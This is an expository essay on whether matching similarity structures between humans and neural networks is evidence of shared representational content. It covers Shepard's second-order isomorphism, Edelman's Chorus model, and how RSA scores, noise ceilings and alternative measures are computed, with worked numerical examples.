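# Representational similarity as evidence of shared content between humans and neural networks

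## What would it mean for a person and a network to represent the same thing?

Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare two systems by checking whether things that produce similar responses in one also produce similar responses in the other. They call such a match representational similarity. Suppose a person judges a photograph of a leopard to be similar to one of a tiger and very different from one of a teapot. A computer vision model matches the person on these photographs if its internal states for the leopard and tiger are close together and its state for the teapot is far from both. Vision models often arrange images much as people do, and some researchers conclude from this that people and models represent the same things.

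Researchers differ in how they describe what two systems share. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the aim as finding out whether different biological systems "represent the world in a similar manner". Representational Similarity Analysis (RSA) correlates two systems' tables of pairwise dissimilarities to look for a second-order isomorphism, a correspondence between relations among objects and relations among their internal representations. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that people's visual and linguistic similarity judgments predicted brain responses to natural scenes, and says its findings suggest a "shared representational format". Two systems could have a similar manner of representing the world, a shared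 format or the same content without having the other two.

### Vehicle and content

In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) defines a representation as a part of a cognitive system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. Its content is what it stands for. Its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a pattern of neural firing.

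An adding machine illustrates the difference between a representation's vehicle and its content. According to Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, a device adds if its physical states map onto numbers so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. The physical states, which might be voltages or the positions of cogs, are the vehicles, and the numbers are the contents.

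Inspecting a vehicle on its own does not reveal its content. The letters g-i-f-t mean a present in English and poison in German, while "seven" and "7" look nothing alike but have the same content. Machine-learning researchers tend to blur the distinction between vehicle and content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that they use "feature" sometimes for a component inside a model, such as a neuron, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who reports that a model "has a leopard feature" may be describing either.

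Contents can also be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* likens the contents of an experience to the information in a newspaper's stories rather than to the contents of a bucket. On one influential view, an experience's content is its accuracy conditions, meaning the conditions under which it is accurate. If a red fish looks blue to someone, the experience is inaccurate, because it would be accurate only if the fish were blue. Some philosophers deny that experiences have accuracy conditions and place the error in the belief the person then forms. That dispute makes little difference to comparing people with models, since anyone who takes this view can compare judgments such as "that is a leopard", which are plainly true or false.

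Two states have the same content only if the same circumstances would make both of them accurate. Suppose a person's state represents a leopard and a model's state represents leopard-like spots. Both are accurate in response to a photograph of a leopard. If a photograph of a sofa in leopard print triggered both states, the model's would be accurate and the person's would be mistaken. The contents therefore differ, even if nobody has ever shown the person or the model such a sofa.

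Content takes more than a reliable link between a state and the world, because representations can be wrong. Egan contrasts states that can misrepresent with smoke, which goes with fire, and tree rings, which go with age. In Martínez's example, a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb cause the same state in an onlooker. If a state's content were whatever causes it, this state would mean "red, or white under a red bulb", and it would never be wrong. Theories of content try to explain why the state's content excludes the white wall, and many appeal to what the state is for or how the rest of the system uses it.

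### From an image to a list of activations

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a few numbers for its colour. A deep neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers made of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs, such as labels for photographs, are mostly right.

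In *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, Kieval (2022) describes the list of activations of all the units in a layer as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. In an invented layer of three units, the leopard might produce (0.9, 0.2, 0.7), the tiger (0.8, 0.3, 0.7) and the teapot (0.1, 0.9, 0.0). The straight-line distance is then about 0.14 between leopard and tiger, 1.27 between leopard and teapot, and 1.16 between tiger and teapot. These three distances make up the layer's similarity structure for the three images.

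A real model has many layers, each with its own similarity structure. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, write that in image classifiers, early layers commonly detect edges, while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) notes that RSA can use any layer. "The model's similarity structure" is therefore always the structure of a layer that a researcher picked.

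Comparing a network's activations with a brain's directly, without using distances, would require a rule for which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the brain data. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) explains that such a rule is hard to find. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) gives the example of a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, that produces more than a thousand numbers for an image, while a brain recording covers 80 neurons, so one list can't be subtracted from the other. Even two artificial networks differ too much in their individual units to be matched neuron to neuron, which is why Kieval takes the vehicles of representation to be patterns across many units.

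Distances between activation patterns can be compared even when two systems have different numbers of units, because systems that respond to the same images have the same number of image pairs to compare. Kieval recounts an early demonstration from 2000, in which Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, varying both how they encoded the input and how many units the middle layer had. The distances between activation points still correlated highly across networks.

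Researchers can estimate the similarity structure for people from brain recordings or behaviour. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* used an odd-one-out task in which 473 participants saw three images and picked the one that fitted least. If several people reject the same image, they probably see the other two as more similar to each other than either is to the rejected one.

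The word "representation" can mislead because machine-learning researchers use it for the list of activations itself. Landau and Keren do not object to this as an engineering term, but in that sense every layer represents every image by definition. Philosophers usually reserve the word for states that play the right sort of role in a system. Calling a layer's activations a representation in the engineering sense therefore leaves open whether they have any content and, if they do, whether some state of a person shares it.

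### The inference

The argument from similarity to shared content has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's similarity structure matches the human one.
2. A match in similarity structure is good evidence of a match in content.
3. So the model and the human share content.

Experiments can establish a match more directly than they can establish that the match is good evidence of shared content, which depends on how often systems with different contents would match anyway. The strength of the evidence is the probability of a match (M) if the two systems share content (S), divided by its probability if they do not: P(M | S) / P(M | not S). If, hypothetically, matches turned up in 90% of cases with shared content and 60% of cases without it, the ratio would be 1.5, and someone who started at even odds should raise their probability of shared content only to 60%. If matches turned up in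 just 5% of the cases without shared content, the same person should raise it to about 95%. So even a very high similarity score may be weak evidence if a model with quite different contents would have scored about as well.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who work on these methods, wrote in *Representational geometry* (2013) that linking neuronal activity to representational content "remains challenging". Landau and Keren raise a similar difficulty for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models come to arrange their inputs alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. They argue that alignment between models "does not by itself warrant conclusions about what those models represent". Their objection leaves open that alignment could be substantial evidence when combined with evidence about how a model uses its states.

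### Five claims that researchers run together

Someone who reports that a person and a model "represent images alike" might mean any of the following, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

- Both systems carry the same information about the images.
- They order the similarities among the images alike.
- They rely on the same features, meaning the same properties of the images.
- Their states have the same content.
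- Their experiences are alike.

In the loosest sense of "represent" in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a state represents anything it carries information about, which means anything it statistically depends on. A person's heart rate therefore represents their excitement. Two systems can carry the same information and still have different similarity structures. The retina's output and later visual areas both carry information about which object is in view, but the retina's output needs much more processing before a simple readout can recover that information. Two photographs of one cat from different angles may produce very different patterns in the retina but similar patterns in later visual areas.

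The 2018 paper *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* concludes that a match in similarity structure shows that a model and a brain share some information, but not that they encode it in the same form. It points out that infinitely many sets of representations produce the same table of dissimilarities. For example, rotating the whole cloud of activation points changes the individual activations but preserves every distance. Baker and colleagues give RSA a slightly stronger reading, as a test of whether two systems hold similar information in a similar format. This reading assumes that each system could use that format, but the test does not show that either does.

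Similarity structure can also fail to reflect what a network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained on known tasks. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even, over two sets of features, had representations less similar to each other than to those of a network that computed only simple linear features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed networks simple enough to solve mathematically. When a solution left the internal representation free to vary, RSA scores varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The scores reliably tracked sameness of function only under constraints that force a unique similarity structure. These are toy networks, and people and large vision models may well be under such constraints, but that needs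 to be shown.

Shared features also do not establish that two systems represent the same thing. Baker and colleagues discuss cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of a texture. Two systems could therefore depend on exactly the same contrast of light and dark while one represents a boundary and the other a texture. They would then make different mistakes, for instance when shown a flat wall with painted stripes.

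Sharing content is also different from sharing experience. Philosophers use "phenomenology" for what an experience is like for the person having it, such as what it is like to see a leopard. Content alone does not imply phenomenology. For example, many theorists attribute content to states of early visual cortex even though the person is not aware of those states. A model could share contents with a person and have no experiences. The dispute over similarity structure is about content, so it does not require a view on whether vision models have experiences.

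### Evidence and constitution

Similarity structure can be understood either as evidence of content or as what constitutes it, in which case having the right structure is all there is to having the content. Kieval attributes a view of the second kind to the philosopher Paul Churchland, for whom a point in a network's activation space gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points.

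Similar structure can be excellent evidence that two representations share content without being what gives them that content. Suppose two surveyors each hand in a table of the road distances among twelve French towns, with code letters in place of the names, and the tables agree to the kilometre. The surveyors almost certainly covered the same towns, since hardly any other twelve towns in France could produce those figures. But A stands for Lyon because the surveyor began in Lyon and wrote down A. If twelve towns in Chile happened to lie at the same distances from one another, a table for them would match as well, but its A would not stand for Lyon.

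The example of the Chilean towns refutes the claim that structure constitutes content, because a single pair of systems with the same structure and different contents is enough to do so. Structure can still be evidence of content, but that evidence is weaker the more common such pairs are among the systems that researchers actually compare.

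## What did Shepard mean by second-order isomorphism?

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1968 that a mind's representations might preserve the relations among objects without each one resembling its object. He and Susan Chipman tested this in 1970 by asking people about the shapes of American states. They wanted to know how one mind relates to the world, which is a different question from whether a person and a vision model represent the same thing.

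### A representation of a square need not be square

According to a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a mental representation stands for an object by resembling it. The representation of a tomato would have something of the tomato's redness and roundness. This resemblance between a single object and its representation is a first-order isomorphism.

Hardly anyone now thinks that the brain state for an object has the object's shape, though parts of the visual cortex do lay out the image from the eye as a distorted map that preserves some of the object's outline. Shepard and Chipman pointed out that an internal copy would not explain recognition, because if seeing a square put a small square in the brain, some further process would still have to recognise that square.

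By "second-order isomorphism", Shepard and Chipman meant a correspondence between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations, rather than between each object and its own representation. For example, they wrote that the internal representation of a square, whatever it is like, should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

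To state it formally, let D(x, y) be how different two objects are, r(x) the internal state that object x produces, and d the difference between two internal states. A strict second-order isomorphism requires that, for any objects x, y, u and v:

D(x, y) < D(u, v) if and only if d(r(x), r(y)) < d(r(u), r(v))

The persimmon example requires much less than this. The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman, who developed Shepard's idea in *Representation is representation of similarities* (1998), ranked representations by how faithful they are. In the least faithful, different objects produce different states, which gives a perceiver no basis for treating a new object like a familiar one. A better representation preserves each object's nearest neighbour, so if a donkey is more like a horse than any other animal, its internal state is also closest to the state for a horse. The most faithful preserves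 the order of all the differences, as in the formula. Someone who knew only that order, for enough objects, could reconstruct how the objects are arranged, apart from the overall size and orientation.

The formula assumes a pairing of states with objects, which r specifies. As with the surveyors' tables of French towns, the match in relations does not explain what made each state stand for its object.

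### The shapes of fifteen states

Shepard and Chipman asked participants to judge how similar 15 US states were in shape, two at a time, for a total of 105 pairs. In one condition the participants had only the names and had to imagine the shapes, and in the other they saw the outlines.

To find the pattern in these judgments, Shepard and Chipman used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of similarities into a map on which similar items lie close together. Older versions needed numerical distances, which people's judgments do not really supply. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* describes the breakthrough as a method that Shepard developed in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal refined in 1964, which needs only the order of the similarities. A computer puts one point for each state on a plane, then shifts the points to bring the order of the distances between them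 closer to the order of the judgments, and stops when further shifts no longer help.

Order alone can fix a map of 15 points closely. Ranking the 105 pairs of points settles 5,460 comparisons of one pair with another, while 26 numbers are enough to describe an arrangement of the points on a plane if its position, orientation and size do not matter. Few arrangements can satisfy that many comparisons, and those that do look much alike.

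The computer does not label the directions on the map, so researchers have to work out what they mean. When people judged patches of colour, the points fell roughly in a circle, much as Newton had arranged the hues. When people who did not know Morse code compared its signals, one direction corresponded to the number of dots and dashes in a signal and the other to the proportion of each. The psychologist Robert Gregson warned in 1975 that some map will fit any data if researchers allow enough dimensions and accept lumpy arrangements. A map is informative only if it helps researchers understand the judgments or predict something new.

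The maps of the states were highly consistent across participants, and states with similar shapes and degrees of elongation lay near one another. The maps were also much the same whether people had seen the outlines or only imagined them. Shepard and Chipman took these results to support a second-order isomorphism between internal representations and external objects.

The agreement between names and outlines is between two sets of judgments by the same people. The two maps would have agreed just as well if the participants had distorted the shapes in the same way when looking and when imagining. Only the grouping of states by their real shapes connects the judgments to the world. This evidence was less exact, because it depended on interpreting the map rather than on separately measuring how different the outlines were.

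A correspondence in relations is also weak evidence of what the representations themselves are like. Shepard's group later used reaction times to show that when people imagine an object turning, they go through internal states that correspond to its intermediate orientations. As Hinton observes, Shepard recognised that this result does not show that the states have the object's spatial form.

### Edelman's chorus of reference shapes

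Shepard had described a relation between mind and world without saying what mechanism could produce it. Edelman proposed one for visual shape. He started from experiments showing that people are rather poor at judging the geometry of a single object, such as the slant or curvature of its surface, but good at judging how similar shapes are. We would expect this if the visual system's function were to preserve similarities between shapes rather than to rebuild each object internally.

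*Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation* also sets out the theory that the visual system represents a shape by its similarity to a number of reference shapes. Edelman's version, which he called Chorus, uses a set of small networks, each trained to recognise one reference object from many viewpoints. The network for cows responds about equally to a cow seen from the side or from the front, and its response weakens as the shape becomes less like a cow's. With *k* networks, an object x produces a list of *k* responses, p(x) = (p₁(x), …, pₖ(x)). The list locates the object among the reference shapes, much as a surveyor locates a point from its bearings to several landmarks.

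Chorus can therefore place objects for which it has no dedicated network. In a pilot version with ten reference objects, a giraffe that was new to the system fell among the other four-legged animals. A manatee, also new, appeared near a van on a two-dimensional map of the results, but in the full ten-dimensional space it was most similar to the tuna, then the cow, then a car. Edelman blamed the system's coarse input, which blurred together objects with similar outlines.

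Edelman argues that such a system preserves the order of similarities because its responses change smoothly as the shape changes, and smooth mappings preserve the order of small distances. In an appendix he weakens this to approximate preservation, which is necessary because a smooth mapping can reverse the order. Suppose one point lies 3 units to the right of a starting point and another lies 2 units above the starting point. If a smooth mapping doubles all vertical distances, the second point moves from 2 to 4 units away, and the first becomes the nearer one. The same reversal happens at any smaller scale, because the mapping still doubles vertical distances. Smoothness does limit these reversals. If the mapping stretches one direction at most twice as much as another, it cannot reverse the order of two small distances from the same point when one is more than double the other.

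Edelman suggested that when two people, a robot and a Martian all see a cat on a mat, they may have only the cat in common. On his account, a system represents a cat when it sees one because its networks tuned to cats respond. So training and causal contact connect the system's states to things in the world. Similarity structure determines how those states are organised and how they extend to new objects, but Edelman did not claim that it alone makes a state refer to a cat.

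### Recovering an arrangement that the experimenters had chosen

The study of the states had no exact description of the objects to compare with the map. Computer-generated shapes can provide one, because the experimenter sets the numbers that produce each shape and can calculate the distance between any two shapes from them. In 1973, Shepard and Gregory Cermak used flat outlines generated this way and found that people's judgments closely followed these distances.

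In 1996, Florin Cutzu and Edelman extended the approach to three-dimensional, animal-like shapes. They chose the shapes' parameters so that the shapes formed a simple pattern, such as a triangle, a square or a cross, in parameter space. Participants saw only the rendered animals, which they compared in pairs, matched after a delay or recalled from long-term memory. Cutzu and Edelman combined response times and errors into a measure of how similar each pair looked, and applied multidimensional scaling.

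The hidden patterns reappeared in the maps. In one experiment, the coefficient of congruence between the recovered arrangement and the true one was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, but randomly shuffled points also scored high, at 0.86 on average. The distance between the two arrangements separates the result from chance more clearly. After Cutzu and Edelman had aligned them as well as possible, it was 0.66, against about 3.14 for shuffled points.

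Control simulations could not recover the pattern from the differences between the raw images, so the participants were not simply comparing pixels. As a second control, Cutzu and Edelman moved each animal's parts to a common centre, which turned it into a star-like nonsense object. The match between the recovered and true patterns was consistently worse for these objects. The second-order isomorphism between people's representations and a set of shapes therefore seems to depend on whether people can make sense of the shapes.

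A model similar to Chorus did almost as well as the people, with a congruence of 0.98 and a remaining distance of 1.11. But this is weak evidence that people use the same mechanism. Edelman said that the human results were compatible with other ways of producing the mapping. Martin Jüttner, a psychologist who commented on the 1998 article, reported that in his group's experiments, several classification models with quite different assumptions had reproduced people's similarity structure about equally well. He concluded that similarity does not identify a single process.

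### How similar are two objects in themselves?

Other commentators questioned whether objects in the world have similarities for a mind to preserve. In *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined*, Hahn and Chater (1998) discuss "distal" similarity, which is similarity among the objects themselves. They argue that any two things are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so there is no fact about which objects are more alike until someone decides which properties count and how much. On their view, Cutzu and Edelman compared the description of the shapes in participants' minds with a description the experimenters had chosen, rather than with the world itself.

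How similar two rectangles are depends on how we describe them. If we compare width and height, a 2 × 2 square is closer to a 3 × 3 square than to a rectangle 1 unit wide and 4 high (the distances are 1.41 and 2.24). If we compare area and the ratio of width to height, the 2 × 2 square is closer to the rectangle (the distances are 5 and 0.75). Both descriptions are accurate and specify the rectangles completely, but a mind that preserved the similarities under one would not preserve those under the other.

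Eisler (1998), in *Distal similarity, shape referents, subjective world, and redundancy*, raises the related objection that similarity in the world should be measurable without asking observers. He had once asked people to compare patterns of two luminous points and expected their judgments to reflect two dimensions, because the points varied in two. The judgments also reflected a third, which he called "cornerness". One could add cornerness to the physical description afterward, but that would define similarity in the world by the observers' judgments, so the two would be guaranteed to match.

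Edelman had anticipated part of this problem. He denied that there is one true set of measurements and treated sets as equivalent if a smooth, angle-preserving mapping converts one into the other. A representation that preserves small-scale similarities under one such description preserves them under all equivalent descriptions. For descriptions that are not equivalent, he appealed to natural selection, which should favour mappings that preserve whatever matters to the organism. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, similarly suggests that principles of the mind may reflect principles of the universe, provided that one states them in spaces suited to biologically significant objects.

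This reply makes the choice of description less arbitrary, but Edelman accepts that two perceivers with different mappings could still have incompatible pictures of the world, and that this would be indistinguishable from their using different descriptions of it. For example, placing the manatee near a van is a mistake if the relevant similarities are biological, but quite reasonable if they are similarities of blurred outline. Second-order isomorphism therefore provides a standard of accuracy only after something else has determined which relations the system is supposed to preserve. An experimenter can determine them for animals generated from a few numbers by choosing the numbers, but can't do this for photographs of real animals.

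The assumption that similarity behaves like distance also drew criticism. Gregson (1998) says in *Metric assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient to describe similarities* that models without this assumption describe people's judgments better. A distance is the same in both directions, yet people often find A more similar to B than B to A. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Another commentator, Peter Földiák, gave the example of a red cherry, a red bus and a green bus. The cherry resembles the red bus in colour and the two buses resemble each other in shape, so if both distances are 1, the cherry and the green bus can be at most 2 apart, even though they seem to have almost nothing in common.

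Edelman's theory already had an answer to such cases, which was to let the importance of each reference shape vary. In his formula, the similarity of A to B is

s(A, B) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(A) · pᵢ(B) · sal(pᵢ, B)

Here the weight wᵢ depends on the context of the comparison, and sal(pᵢ, B) measures how useful the i-th reference shape is for telling B apart from other things. Because the last term depends on B but not on A, swapping A and B can change the result. Extra weights make almost any model fit better, so this formula does not refute Gregson's claim that rival models are superior. But the definition of second-order isomorphism needs only an order of differences, so it could still apply without distances. Because the weights vary with context, people's similarity structures also vary, and anyone who compares a person with a model has to choose one.

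### Matching the world and matching each other

Shepard compared one table of differences describing the objects with another describing a mind. Studies that compare people with neural networks, including those that use RSA, a descendant of Shepard's work, instead compare tables for two systems. This avoids Hahn and Chater's objection because researchers no longer have to say how similar a leopard and a tiger really are, but it also leaves them without a standard for judging either system right or wrong.

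Two systems can match perfectly while both misrepresent the world. Vertical lines tend to look longer than horizontal lines of the same length. Suppose a person and a model both overestimate vertical lines by 10%. Lines A and B are both 10 cm long, but A is horizontal and B is vertical. Line C is horizontal and 11 cm long.

| Pair | Actual difference in length | Difference for both the person and the model |
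|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 cm | 1 cm |
| B and C | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| A and C | 1 cm | 1 cm |

The person's differences correlate perfectly with the model's, and both correlate at −0.5 with the actual differences. If both systems represent length, they share the mistaken content that B is longer than A. Systems can share content that is wrong, so comparing them with each other is a sensible way to look for shared content. But we couldn't tell from the last column alone that the systems were mistaken, or that they were representing length at all.

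Conversely, two perceivers' similarity structures can conflict even when neither has made an error. One might accurately arrange the three rectangles by width and height, and the other by area and proportion.

Under strict second-order isomorphism, the order of differences is identical at each step, so if people's similarities match the world's and a model's match people's, the model's must match the world's. This inference fails for the partial matches that experiments usually find. If the person's table correlates at 0.7 with the world's and the model's correlates at 0.7 with the person's, the correlation between the model's table and the world's can be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1.

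## How is representational similarity measured?

The most common method is RSA, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008 to compare brain recordings, behaviour and computational models.

### From images to a score

A researcher first shows the same set of images to a person and a neural network. The researcher records the activations in one layer of the network and the activity in a region of the person's brain, perhaps in each voxel, a small cube of tissue in a functional MRI scan.

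The choice of items can matter more than the effect under study. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels, because two resonances of the vocal tract provide an independent map of how vowels should be arranged. They used RSA to compare this map with 27 representations, including trained speech models and simple descriptions of sound frequencies, in 15 languages. The trained models scored about 0.05 higher than the simple descriptions. Changing which vowels were compared, with their number held fixed, moved this gap by 0.146 on average, while going from 5 vowels to 28 hardly moved it. Rankings of models stayed stable across these choices, but rankings of languages did not. Photographs have no such independent map, so when a different set of images changes the result, a researcher can't tell which result is right.

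The researcher then needs a distance between two responses. If *x* and *y* are the responses to two images and *k* runs over the units, two common choices are

Euclidean distance: d(x, y) = √Σₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²

correlation distance: d(x, y) = 1 − r(x, y)

where *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across units. These can disagree badly. Suppose three units respond to image A with (1, 2, 3), to B with (2, 4, 6) and to C with (3, 2, 1). The correlation distance from A is 0 for B and 2, the maximum, for C. But the Euclidean distance from A is 3.74 for B and only 2.83 for C, so C is now the more similar image. Correlation distance ignores how strongly the units respond overall. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that this makes it a useful complement to studies of a region's overall activation.

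The distances go into a dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every image. Its diagonal is zero, because an image does not differ from itself, and its upper half mirrors its lower half. *N* images therefore give N(N − 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 6 for four images and 4,186 for 92.

Finally, the researcher lists these numbers for each system in the same order and correlates the lists:

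RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y)

The usual choice for ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the dissimilarities. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlation because there is usually no reason to expect one system's distances to be proportional to the other's.

Here is an invented example with four images:

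| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Car and van | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Wolf and van | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 7.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Dog and van | 8 | 5 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Wolf and car | 8.5 | 6 | 0.78 | 5 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation for *m* pairs is 1 − 6Σδ²/(m(m² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The squared differences here add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

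Most of that score comes from separating animals from vehicles. A model that made no other distinction, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between the groups, would score 0.83. A model that separated the groups but ordered the within-group pairs at random, and likewise the between-group pairs, would average only 0.69, so Spearman's correlation favors the first model because of its ties. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a for comparisons involving models with ties. It averages over every two entries in the table, counting +1 if both systems order them the same way, −1 if they order them oppositely and 0 for a tie. On this measure the model in the table scores 0.73, and the model with ties scores 0.53, as do the random orderings on average. In a simulation where Nili and colleagues knew the true matrix, two matrices based only on categories scored higher than the true one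 on Spearman's correlation, but the true matrix scored highest on Kendall's tau-a.

### The pairing of images

RSA compares the human entry for dog and wolf with the model's entry for the same pair. The researcher matches the entries using the photographs that both systems saw, because the numbers alone don't identify which row is the dog's.

There are 24 ways to pair the four human rows with the four model rows. If we pair the human dog with the model's car, wolf with van, car with dog, and van with wolf, the rank correlation rises from 0.89 to 1. The human's closest pair, dog and wolf, now matches the model's closest pair, car and van, and the other entries are in the same order too. Someone who had only the two tables would conclude that the model's state for a car corresponds to the person's state for a dog.

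RSA therefore takes the pairing as given. An RSA score depends on both the structure in the tables and the record of which photograph produced which response. The tables don't contain that record. Larger sets of images leave fewer good alternative pairings, and some researchers use a different method to try to recover the pairing from structure alone.

Shuffling the pairing also tests significance. In the example, 4 of the 24 pairings, including the correct one, score at least 0.89, so a random pairing would do as well one time in six. Four images are far too few for this test. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven, and their software requires 20.

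Passing the significance test does not establish much. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, which used 92 images, all but one of the candidate matrices were significantly related to the simulated brain region, although several of the correlations were very small. Models can also score well above zero without being trained on speech. In the vowel study by Khaous and Wisniewski, trained speech models had a median score of 0.90, but networks with random weights reached 0.50, and a model trained only on images reached 0.33.

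### The noise ceiling

A model can score below 1 because it is wrong or because the human data are noisy. The noise ceiling is the score we should expect from the true model, given the noise in the data. Nobody has the true model, so Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from how well the participants agree with one another.

Researchers estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach given the noise in the data, by calculating two bounds. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of all participants' matrices, then take the mean of these correlations. This overestimates the ceiling because each person's own noise is part of the average. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of the others' matrices. This underestimates the ceiling because an average of fewer people is noisier.

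Suppose the human figures in the example summarise three people, who ranked the six pairs as follows:

| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Car and van | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf and van | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog and van | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Wolf and car | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The upper bound is 0.93 and the lower bound is 0.85. We should compare these with the model's average correlation with the individuals, which is 0.79 (the mean of 0.89, 0.83 and 0.66). The model's correlation with the group's table, also 0.89, isn't comparable because averaging the group has already removed some of the noise. So the model falls short of the ceiling, although three people and six pairs are too few to conclude much from this.

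If the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, it makes sense to collect better data next, because researchers can't tell from the existing data what the model still gets wrong. The ceiling also treats every disagreement between participants as noise, even if they really see the images differently. It doesn't protect against errors that everyone shares, either. Khaous and Wisniewski found that their vowel map was highly reproducible, but point out that it would be just as reproducible if the software always misread a certain sound in the same way.

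### Where the human numbers come from

Researchers can collect human dissimilarity judgments in several ways. The simplest is to show people two images at a time and ask them to rate how different the images are, say from 1 to 10. This method assumes that people use the scale consistently, so that a 7 on the first trial means the same as a 7 an hour later, when the participant has seen how varied the images are. It is also slow, because rating every pair of 92 images once takes 4,186 trials.

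A faster method is to have participants drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different they seem. A single arrangement of 20 pictures yields 190 distances. But this method assumes that two dimensions are enough to represent the similarities, and at most three pictures can all be equally far apart on a screen. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people arrange many smaller subsets and combining the results.

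In the odd-one-out task, participants see three images and pick the one least like the other two, so they don't need a rating scale. Researchers assume that the two remaining images looked most alike, and estimate a pair's similarity from how often participants leave it together. A set of 1,000 images has about 166 million possible triplets, so researchers test a fraction of them and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The results therefore also depend on that model's assumptions.

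A choice among three items also carries less information than a rating. The dog, wolf, car and van form only four triplets, each with either a lone vehicle or a lone animal. If participants follow the human dissimilarities in the example, they and the model will always pick that item as the odd one out. Their choices would agree perfectly, and the resulting table would have only two values, one for pairs of the same kind and one for mixed pairs. Finer differences would appear only with noisy choices or a wider range of images.

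Nili and colleagues also mention indirect measures, such as how often people confuse two objects or how long they take to tell them apart. These measures rely on the assumption that similar things are harder to distinguish.

People's judgments and brain recordings can produce different tables. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a comparison of people's judgments with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Both separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but the judgments also emphasised the differences between humans and other animals and between natural and man-made objects, which were not very pronounced in the brain data. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* found that judged similarities did correlate with activity across much of the occipital and temporal cortex, and that a correlation appeared within 80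 to 100 milliseconds of an image being shown.

Context also changes people's similarity judgments. Asked to pick the odd one out of a dog, a wolf and a van, almost anyone would pick the van. If a hamster replaced the van, some people would pick the wolf because the other two are pets. The third item changes which properties of the dog and the wolf seem relevant. An ordinary vision model processes each image separately, so the distance between its representations of the dog and the wolf is the same whatever else is in the set. A comparison therefore uses fixed distances from the model but human judgments averaged over whatever contexts the experiment included.

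### What other measures ignore

*Mind over metrics*, by the neuroscientist Alex Williams in The Transmitter, cites a review that counted more than 30 alternatives to RSA. These measures differ mainly in which changes to a system's responses leave their scores unchanged.

Let X and Y be the two systems' responses, with a row for each image, a column for each unit and every column shifted to have a mean of zero. Write ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Then three of the main alternatives are:

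- Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA): ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)
- Procrustes distance: the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ for any rotation or reflection Q
- Linear prediction: the fit of XM to Y for the best linear map M

CKA resembles RSA but compares the responses to each pair of images using inner products instead of distances. An inner product combines the strength of the two responses with the angle between them. Williams notes that the two methods become formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible. In linear prediction, the researcher predicts each unit in Y from a weighted sum of the units in X, and can use any weights.

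| Measure | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance and rank correlation | Rotation, uniform scaling, any distortion that keeps the order of the distances |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation; uniform scaling too, if the researcher first gives both clouds the same size |
| Linear prediction | Any invertible linear map of the predicting system |

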